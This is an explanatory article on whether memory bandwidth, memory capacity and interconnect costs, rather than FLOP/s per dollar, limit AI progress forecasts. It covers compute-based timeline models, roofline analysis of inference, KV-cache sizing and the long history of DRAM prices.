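# Forecasting AI Progress from Memory, Bandwidth and Interconnect Costs

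## What do AI forecasts extrapolate, and what do they leave out?

AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. Many are based on compute, the amount of arithmetic used to build and run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The hardware figure that forecasters most often project forward is FLOP/s per dollar, a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. This figure rose fairly steadily from 2006 to 2021.

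Buyers of AI hardware pay for arithmetic, memory to hold the model, and links to exchange data between chips. The prices of memory and links follow their own trends. Forecasters who count only FLOP assume, usually without discussion, that memory and links keep up with arithmetic.

### How a compute-based timeline works

The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), which she took to mean a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

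The affordable amount in year t is a product:

C(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)

Forecasters call the product S × P × A effective compute, where S is the number of dollars the largest project spends on a training run, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed for a given result since 2020. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, Cotra assumes that spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra also assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement, and that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit.

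To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the largest project in 2025 spends $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so its run uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth in spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, better hardware adds 0.4, and better algorithms add another 0.4 (one doubling every 2.5 years). Effective compute then doubles 1.3 times a year, which is about 2.5-fold annual growth, and reaches 10^32 FLOP in just under 14 years. If hardware improved half as fast and nothing else changed, it would take about two and a half years longer.

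The other half of the method estimates how much computation training would require. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates, or anchors, from it. Some are based on the computation that brains or evolution performed. The neural network anchors start from the brain's speed and multiply by the amount of training data, which depends on the "horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped.

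| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain's speed, horizon up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Horizon up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Horizon up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
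| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. For each year, the model adds up the chances that effective compute has passed each requirement, weighted as in the table. This gave roughly an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra's stated median was 2050.

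Cotra singled out compute because many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. Compute also comes in a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Even so, the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and Cotra named the horizon length, rather than anything about hardware, as the largest source of uncertainty. On the supply side, a 2025 check by John Crox found that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

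Later models mostly kept the supply side but changed how they estimate the compute required. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, published its current model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases the requirement on a benchmark instead of the human brain. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, to estimate the effective compute at which AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternative measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and the revenue of AI companies. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring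 a deliberate slowdown.

This model's hardware input is a projection of the leading company's stock of compute, which the model splits in fixed shares between training, research experiments and running AI coders. FLOP/s per dollar is one of the factors that determine how large that stock can get. The group counts compute in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defines the unit by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The unit therefore doesn't measure memory or the links between chips.

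Memory does enter Dean's forecast in two other ways. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them, and he thought memory production was one of two bottlenecks on making more chips. He also argued that TPP is a strong proxy for the compute needed to run models as well as train them, but he used memory bandwidth instead to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once.

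In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said that it had not updated its input series since December 2025, and that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". That doubt is about software as much as hardware, but it applies to any forecast that reduces a data centre to its FLOP count.

### How analysts measure FLOP/s per dollar

The standard source on past GPU price-performance is a 2022 Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips on which developers train most AI models. Epoch divided each GPU's peak speed by its price and fitted a line through releases from 2006 to 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), almost exactly the 2.5 years that Cotra had assumed. Among the 26 GPUs in the sample known to have been used by machine-learning researchers, it doubled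 faster, every 2.07 years, though Epoch suspected that this partly reflected laboratories buying better chips over time.

Timeline models use the total computation a dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar, rather than the speed it buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Total computation per dollar is the speed per dollar multiplied by the seconds the chip runs and the share of peak speed it achieves. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and cost around $30,000 in 2023, or 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Three years of use at 40% of peak gives about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of the server, network and electricity.

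The 2022 study had a blind spot, in that a GPU few people bought counted as much as a best-seller. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by sales. For each quarter it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(TPP × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The series covers 24 kinds of chip. TPP puts chips that calculate with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers on one scale, since halving the bits usually doubles the speed. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

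The figure rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, which took about four fifths of tracked spending by the last quarter of 2025. The H100 gained only about a quarter in performance per dollar over three years, in constant dollars, while a GB300 offered 2.3 times what an H100 did. Epoch uses a single price for nearly every other chip, so its data can't show price cuts on those chips within a generation. With only three years of data, the fitted rate also depends heavily on when one generation replaced another.

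The series also mixes two kinds of price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch uses the prices customers paid, which include the designer's profit margin. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look like better value, and Google's TPU v6e scores nearly six times as high as the H100. Some of that gap comes from engineering, but some comes from comparing a market price with something close to a manufacturing cost.

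The numerator is also flawed, because TPP comes from specification sheets and describes a speed that real workloads rarely reach. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50% of peak and attributes the shortfall to memory bottlenecks and network delays. If utilization stayed constant, it would only shift the trend line up or down, but it is hard to tell whether it does. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into its drivers, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models. They showed a slight rise, about 1.1-fold a year, and Epoch left utilization out of the breakdown. The rise is mildly reassuring for anyone who extrapolates FLOP alone, but the estimates cover only training, where developers can rearrange the work to suit the chip.

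### Memory and interconnect

DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and buyers usually compare its prices per gigabyte. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM dies mounted right beside the processor. It is much faster to read than ordinary DRAM but costs more per gigabyte. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on in late 2025, has a memory capacity of 288 gigabytes of HBM. Its memory bandwidth is about 8 terabytes a second, so reading all of that memory once takes about 36 milliseconds. Capacity limits how much of a model fits on the chip, while bandwidth limits how quickly the processor gets the data it needs, and a chip can have plenty of one but too little of the other.

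A large model does not fit on one chip. Just storing a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at one byte each takes four GB300s. The chips must then exchange data over links, which are collectively called interconnect. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, each of the 72 GPUs has a connection of 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, so together they can act almost as one machine with about 20 terabytes of HBM. Such a group is called a scale-up system, and an older server with 8 linked GPUs is a smaller example. Data moves over slower networks between racks and between sites.

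FLOP/s per dollar leaves out memory, bandwidth and interconnect, and sometimes the omission changes the ranking of chips. Nvidia made the H20 for China, under US limits on chip exports. In Epoch's table, it has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, yet buyers spent an estimated $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. A good part of that spending happened because Chinese companies could not legally buy the better chips. But the H20 also reads its memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, which can matter more than peak speed for running a trained model.

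Peak arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory and interconnect bandwidth for years, so leaving bandwidth out of forecasts could be a growing problem. The question is whether memory and interconnect costs predict the size of the largest model that developers can train and serve better than FLOP/s per dollar does. The answer also matters for law, because governments have written limits on AI in units of compute.

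### Two curves for a falling cost

To forecast with component costs, one has to extrapolate them, and there are two standard formulas for doing so. The time trend, a generalisation of Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, makes cost fall at a constant rate with the calendar:

c(t) = c₀ · e^(−mt)

The experience curve, or Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936, ties cost to X, the total number of units ever made:

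c(t) = a · X(t)^(−b)

Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* uses solar panels as its prime example. Their price fell 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, which makes b about 0.32. Over four decades, the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt, which takes about 25 doublings at that learning rate. Most products, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow this pattern.

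The formulas look like rival explanations, but while production grows exponentially no cost record can separate them. Let yearly output be q₀ · e^(gt). Adding up all past output gives X(t) = (q₀/g) · e^(gt), which grows at the same rate g. Put this into the experience curve and it becomes

c(t) = a · (q₀/g)^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

which is the time trend with m = bg. Every value of m that fits the data corresponds to a value of b that fits equally well.

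AI chips illustrate this roughly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the 49% growth in performance per dollar means that the price of a unit of performance fell by a third each year. Equivalently, it fell by 26% with each doubling of output (b ≈ 0.44). The time trend and the experience curve give different forecasts only if output growth changes. If it dropped to 1.5-fold a year, the time trend would still put the price after five years at 14% of its starting level, while the experience curve would put it at 41%.

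Cases where something other than price sets production are therefore the most informative. Our World in Data cites a study by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer of American weapons in the Second World War, when military need rather than low prices drove output. Prices fell faster as production surged, and the decline slowed once the war ended. This supports the view that production experience causes prices to fall, at least in wartime factories.

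The record for AI chips shows the opposite pattern. Sales surged in 2023 while performance per dollar barely moved, and the large gains came later, when sales were growing more slowly. I would not put much weight on this, because the record covers only three years and most of the figures are purchase prices, which include the seller's margin, whereas both formulas describe production cost. The problem is worse for memory, because its market price rose several-fold during 2025 and 2026 and neither formula has a term for shortages.

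## When does memory or interconnect limit an AI model?

Memory and interconnect prices matter to a forecast only if those parts, rather than arithmetic, limit the model. Which part is the limit depends on the chip and the task. In principle, an H100 can run its arithmetic units at full speed while a language model processes a long document, but at less than 1% of that speed while the same model generates a reply for a single user.

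### The roofline rule

A chip cannot multiply numbers that have not yet arrived from memory, so its speed depends on how much work it gets out of each byte it reads. Computer architects call this ratio the arithmetic intensity of a computation:

I = FLOP performed / bytes read from memory

The roofline rule, which the computer scientist Samuel Williams and his colleagues proposed, puts a ceiling on speed:

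achievable FLOP/s = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak FLOP/s and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the ceiling slopes upward like a roof, then goes flat at the critical intensity, P/B. Bandwidth limits computations below this intensity, and arithmetic limits those above it.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists the H100 at 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip's critical intensity is about 590 operations per byte. The rule gives an upper bound because it assumes that the chip reads and calculates at the same time without pausing.

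### Generating text for one user

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A dense model uses every parameter (or weight) to produce each token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. In this example, the model writes for a single user.

- To produce one token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes of weights. At 3.35 terabytes a second this takes 21 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.
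- Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations per token and an arithmetic intensity of 2.
- At 48 tokens a second the chip performs 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.34% of its peak.

A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster at this job.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip generates the next token for many users in the same step. It reads the weights only once for all of them, so arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the number of users and reaches the critical value at about 296. Each user would still get 48 tokens a second, and the chip would produce about 14,000 tokens a second in total, at full arithmetic speed.

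*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of low intensity by running two small language models of nearly the same size, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel server processor. BERT processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 produces them one at a time. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took far longer because it read much more data from memory for each operation. The test used one sequence at a time on an ordinary processor, which is the case where memory slows a model most, and the paper notes that large batches weaken the effect.

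### The KV cache

The figure of 296 users leaves out a second kind of data, the KV cache. For each token in a conversation, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The chip stores these lists in the KV cache instead of recomputing them, and it must read the whole cache again for each new token.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one conversation:

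bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 70B models have 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, each token adds about a third of a megabyte. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes of memory, and one of 128,000 takes 42.

The weights leave 10 gigabytes free on the H100, enough for seven conversations of 4,096 tokens. With seven users, the chip uses about 2% of its peak arithmetic speed. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens doesn't fit.

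More memory would help, but only up to a point. Let N be the number of users, W the size of the weights, K the cache per user and F the operations per token. Then each step takes at least as long as the larger of two times:

reading time = (W + N × K) / B

arithmetic time = N × F / P

In conversations of 4,096 tokens, each extra user adds 0.40 milliseconds of reading from memory and only 0.08 milliseconds of arithmetic. Reading therefore takes longer at every batch size, and even an H100 with unlimited memory capacity would stay below a fifth of its peak arithmetic speed. Arithmetic can become the limit only if conversations are shorter than about 730 tokens. Patel and Singh reach the same conclusion in general terms. Batching spreads the time spent reading the weights over many users, but each user adds a separate cache to read, so the attention step, where the model looks back at earlier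 tokens, stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

Developers have responded by changing their models to need less cache. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, every attention head kept its own keys and values, and a conversation of 4,096 tokens would need 19 gigabytes of cache. Llama 70B needs about a fifteenth of that, mainly because groups of heads share one set of keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which cuts the cache about tenfold compared with the original design. So parameter count alone doesn't determine how much memory a model needs. But increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 multiplies the cache by 32, which outweighs a tenfold saving.

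### Prefill, decode and pretraining

Running a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and builds the KV cache. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time.

Prefill works like a large batch even for a single user, because the chip applies the same weights to every token of the input. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model has an arithmetic intensity of about 8,000, far above the H100's critical value. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 290 milliseconds at peak speed. Generating 4,096 tokens for one user would take at least 86 seconds, about 300 times as long as the prefill arithmetic. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by compute and decode as inherently limited by memory.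 Many operators now run the two phases on different servers so they can choose a batch size for each.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, resembles prefill in that the chips process thousands of tokens together, so each read of the weights supports a lot of arithmetic. But it needs much more memory capacity, because the chips must keep intermediate results until they have worked out how to adjust the weights. Gholami and colleagues describe a method that discards most of these results and recomputes them when needed, which cuts memory use up to fivefold while adding 20% more computation.

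Large training runs reach only 30–50% of peak speed, but a FLOP count has still measured pretraining tolerably well because pretraining has high arithmetic intensity. It describes decode poorly because decode has low arithmetic intensity. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises on problems, falls in between because the model writes its attempts token by token, and that part of the work has the same memory limits as decode.

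### What newer models do to the balance

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer. The amount of arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, but memory must hold all of the model's parameters.

Mistral's open model Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. Decoding for one user on an H100 takes only about 26 billion operations and 13 gigabytes of memory reads per token, so it is faster than with a dense model of the same total size. Large batches lose much of this advantage because different users' tokens need different experts. In each step, the chip reads nearly all 46.7 gigabytes but still does arithmetic only for each token's active parameters. Ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit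 at about 1,070 users, compared with 296 for a dense model.

Ma and Patterson conclude that the design helps training, because developers can enlarge a model for a modest increase in training cost, but makes inference (running the trained model) harder, because the model needs more memory and communication. A forecaster who counts only training FLOP would see a modest increase and miss most of the growth in the hardware needed to serve the model.

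Long contexts and reasoning both shift the limit toward memory. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate thoughts before it answers, which moves more of the work from prefill to decode and enlarges the cache. With Llama 70B, 10,000 tokens of thinking add 3.3 gigabytes to the cache per user. Ma and Patterson judge that mixture-of-experts designs, reasoning and long contexts all make memory capacity and memory bandwidth, rather than compute, the main bottlenecks. Long inputs also add arithmetic during prefill, but every later decode step has to read the resulting cache.

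Ma and Patterson name one development, diffusion language models, that raises the demand for arithmetic alone. These models draft all their tokens together and then refine them over several passes. If they replaced today's models, which generate one token at a time, much of the case for forecasting from memory would weaken.

Once a model no longer fits on one chip, interconnect sets a third limit on speed, equal to the bandwidth of the links multiplied by the operations performed per byte sent. In decode, the delay of each message often matters more than bandwidth, because the messages are small and frequent. Suppose eight H100s share every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model. Together they can read the weights in 2.6 milliseconds, but they must also exchange results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, the exchanges would add 1.6 milliseconds,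 which faster memory would not reduce. Before large language models, data centres usually ran inference on a single chip, so according to Ma and Patterson their network designers focused more on high bandwidth for training than on low delay.

Chip makers have started to build separate hardware for the two phases. When Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026, no GPU or Google TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference. In March, Nvidia added the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for fast inference, to its Rubin generation. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says the Rubin GPU, the Vera processor and Groq 3 each suit a different phase of the work.

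Nvidia planned a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with about a tenth of the memory bandwidth of its ordinary Rubin GPU. *Another Giant Leap*, a report on Nvidia's 2025 plans by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2 terabytes a second for the CPX and 20.5 for the Rubin GPU as then planned. The CPX was to use a type of memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. This design makes sense only if arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits prefill.

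### How fast each quantity has grown

The idea that memory falls behind arithmetic is older than modern AI. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, the fetches alone take more than one cycle per operation on average, and faster arithmetic no longer speeds up the program. Wulf and McKee pointed out that processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially but processors were improving faster, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially.

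Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against server hardware released over the 20 years from 1998. Peak FLOP/s grew 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, they grew about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold, respectively.

Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 machine-learning chips also found that FLOP/s grew faster than memory, but by a smaller margin than Gholami found. FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years (1.8-fold every two years), while memory capacity and memory bandwidth each doubled about every 4 years (1.4-fold every two years). Much of the difference between the two FLOP/s growth rates probably comes from number formats. Epoch AI held the format fixed at 32 bits and counted the move to 16-bit numbers separately, as a further gain of about tenfold.

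Chips released since then have changed this in one respect. The next table compares three generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, using Nvidia's current specification for Rubin. The first row gives each chip's speed in its fastest number format, converted to 8-bit equivalents. NVLink is Nvidia's link between the GPUs in a scale-up system.

| Per GPU | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Growth, H100 to Rubin |
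|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic, PFLOP/s (8-bit equivalent) | 2.0 | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | 67 | 80 | 130 | 1.9-fold |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 | 5.7-fold |
| NVLink bandwidth, TB/s (both directions) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3-fold |

Averaged over four years, low-precision arithmetic grew 3.0-fold every two years, the same as the old rate. Memory bandwidth grew 2.4-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.8-fold every two years, both well above Gholami's rates. The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth still widened, but much more slowly than before. These rates are rough because they compare only two chips from one company. Part of the growth also comes from building a bigger product, since an H100 has one processor die and five stacks of HBM, while a Rubin GPU has two dies and eight stacks.

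Whether memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic speed depends on the number format. From the H100 to Rubin, the critical intensity fell from 20 operations per byte to about 7 at 32 bits and from about 300 to 210 at 16 bits, so bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic speed in both formats. At 8 bits, which developers increasingly use, the critical intensity rose from 590 to 910. The dense 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need a batch of about 460 users on Rubin, rather than 296 on the H100, to keep the arithmetic units busy.

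Whether the gap between computing speed and bandwidth is growing depends on the precision used to measure speed. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. At 64-bit precision, the gap has since shrunk. According to Nvidia, Rubin's 64-bit vector units perform 33 trillion operations a second, against 34 trillion for the H100's. The prediction holds only for low-precision arithmetic, where Nvidia now focuses most of its effort.

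Most of the recent gain in bandwidth comes from the memory stacks themselves. HBM4, the memory in Rubin, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as its predecessors. But a Rubin GPU still holds 288 gigabytes, the same as the previous generation's GB300. During decode, a chip filled with weights and conversations reads nearly all its memory at each step. A GB300 can do this 28 times a second and a Rubin GPU 67 times, so each user of a dense model gets text more than twice as fast, but the same number of users fit in memory.

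Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026 with 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, well above what the HBM4 standard requires. SemiAnalysis reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach that target and expected early shipments to deliver closer to 20 terabytes a second. On 2 November, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* that Nvidia had lowered the official figure to 19.2 and cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0 terabytes a second. The figure for the eight-GPU server version fell further, to about 16 terabytes a second per GPU, roughly what eight HBM4 stacks deliver at the standard speed.

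Rubin's arithmetic speed did not change, so its TPP did not change, and a forecast in H100-equivalents would stay the same too. But the upper limit on its decode speed fell by 13%.

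## How has the price of DRAM changed?

Memory makers build HBM from much the same cells as ordinary DRAM, so whatever stops DRAM from getting cheaper also affects AI chips. DRAM has a far longer price record than HBM, so it is the better test of the experience curve.

For about half a century, the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell by roughly a third each year. Around 2012, the decline slowed to 0–15% a year. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the price of a common chip rose more than fivefold. The slowdown has a physical cause that will probably last. The recent surge comes from a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what memory costs to make.

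### The long decline

John McCallum collected memory prices going back to 1957. Bergal (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, fitted a trend to them and found that the price per gigabyte fell about 36% a year, or tenfold every five years. The entries before 1970 are for older technologies, because DRAM was not yet on sale. A series from the market research firm Objective Analysis, which starts in 1991, shows a fall of 33% a year, though Bergal could not establish that it was independent of McCallum's. IC Insights' *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) also reports a fall of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012, which amounts to a drop of about 800,000-fold over those 34 years.

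These series track different prices. McCallum's data, which Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends to 2026, records the cheapest retail listing. IC Insights reports an average price per bit. Large buyers such as cloud companies negotiate contract prices directly with the memory makers. The differences hardly matter over decades, but they can be large during a shortage.

The decline was also uneven. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) uses a price index that follows the same chips from quarter to quarter, so changes in the mix of products don't distort it. On this index, prices fell 46% a year from 1974 to 1980, 43% from 1980 to 1985, 25% from 1985 to 1990, 17% from 1990 to 1995, and 46% in the late 1990s. Flamm links the slower decline from 1985 to 1995 to a series of trade disputes that set the US and Europe against Asian memory makers. New generations of manufacturing technology still arrived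 about every three years throughout, so changes in the price of DRAM can differ from changes in its manufacturing cost for years.

Flamm also explains why the cost fell so reliably. Leaving out packaging and testing, the cost of a bit is

cost per bit = processing cost per area of silicon / working bits per area of silicon

Until the mid-1990s, a new generation of equipment arrived every three years and made the smallest feature on a chip about 30% narrower, which halved the area of each circuit element. The processing cost per area rose only slowly, because makers periodically switched to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. The cost per element therefore roughly halved every three years, a fall of 21% a year. When the industry moved to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, the same arithmetic gave a fall of almost 30% a year.

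DRAM beat that pace for long periods because designers also made the memory cell more compact. SemiAnalysis's *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) puts the density gain in the best years at a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold per decade. If the processing cost per area stayed constant, that would lower the cost per bit by 37% a year, almost exactly the rate at which McCallum's prices fell. Denser chips can therefore account for nearly the whole decline.

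### The break around 2012

IC Insights found that the price per bit of DRAM fell by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. In 2017 it rose 47%, the largest rise since 1978. The change was even sharper in Flamm's data, where the Bank of Korea's export price index for DRAM fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until the end of 2016. Bergal found a milder change, with the decline slowing to 15% a year from 2010 in McCallum's data and 12% in the Objective Analysis series.

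The measures disagree partly because their periods end in different years. A fall of 3% a year from 2012 to 2017 leaves the price at 86% of its 2012 level. But the price jumped 47% in 2017, so in 2016 it was at 58%, which is a fall of 13% a year and close to Bergal's figures. The end date can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Korean index stops before 2017 and is still flat. Flamm believes that this index keeps the same product weights for five years at a time, which may make it slow to reflect a switch to cheaper chips. On every measure, the decline slowed to less than half its earlier rate.

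From 2018 to mid-2025, prices swung widely with little overall decline. Server memory prices peaked in 2018 at about $1 per gigabit, or $8 per gigabyte, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Patel and his co-authors tracked the 16-gigabit chip, which became widely available around 2016 and was still the most common type in 2024. It cost about $3 per gigabyte at first, peaked at nearly $5, and was back to about $3 by the year to September 2024. US consumer prices rose about 30% over those eight years, so the chip became roughly a quarter cheaper in real terms. The same analysis also gives a tenfold fall in DRAM prices over the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with its own chip prices.

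Ma and Patterson found a faster decline more recently. A gigabyte of conventional DRAM cost 0.54 times as much in 2025 as in 2022, a fall of 19% a year. Much of this drop was probably the downswing of a price cycle, since the 16-gigabit chip cost about the same in 2024 as in 2016.

### Why the memory cell stopped shrinking

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor, with a single transistor controlling access to it. According to Patel and his co-authors, a freshly written capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a bitline, a long wire shared with many other cells. The bitline's capacitance is about five times larger than the cell's, so the charge spreads out and changes the voltage only slightly. A sense amplifier at the end of the wire must detect that change.

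If designers make the capacitor narrower, it holds less charge and the signal gets weaker. They can compensate by making it taller, because the charge depends on the surface area of the capacitor's walls. A cylinder with half the diameter must be twice as tall to hold the same charge. After decades of shrinking, capacitors are about 1,000 nanometres tall and only tens of nanometres wide, a ratio approaching 100 to 1. To build them, factories must etch billions of deep, narrow holes in each chip, keep them straight, and coat their walls with several flawless layers a few nanometres thick.

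Sense amplifiers must get narrower as the bitlines move closer together, but smaller amplifiers are less sensitive, and the signal they detect is also weaker. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on memory chip design, describes the same limits in the newest generation of DRAM in mass production. Its cells have higher resistance and lower capacitance than earlier ones, so they are harder to read and lose their data sooner.

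Ma and Patterson measure the slowdown by the capacity of a single die. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years, but a fourfold increase from the 8-gigabit die, which appeared in 2014, will take more than ten. Annual growth has therefore fallen from between 26% and 59% to less than 15%. Patel and his co-authors instead measure density, or bits per area, and find that it only doubled in a decade. Density is the better guide to cost because makers can also raise a die's capacity by making it larger, which doesn't make each bit cheaper.

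Under Flamm's formula, doubling density in a decade lowers the cost per bit by at most 7% a year, compared with 37% when density rose a hundredfold in the same time. If processing costs also rise, the cost per bit falls more slowly or not at all. *The Kernel's Write* (2026), a paper on cheaper alternatives to DRAM, describes the cost per bit as flat for more than a decade, but it assumes this for its proposal and doesn't measure it. The claim fits chip prices from 2016 to 2024 better than it fits McCallum's data from the early 2010s.

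New cell designs could restart the decline for a while. Today's cells have an area of 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. Standing the transistor upright would cut this by a third, to 4F², and the Chinese company CXMT demonstrated such a chip in 2023. But 4F² is the theoretical minimum for a cell in a single layer, so this gain can happen only once. Further progress would require a smaller F or cells stacked in layers, which Patel and his co-authors expect to take years.

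### Three suppliers and a boom-and-bust market

More than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s. According to Flamm, every Japanese firm and most Taiwanese ones later left the market, and the last European producer, Qimonda, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had more than 95% of the market by 2024, according to Patel et al. CXMT has since taken some of that share.

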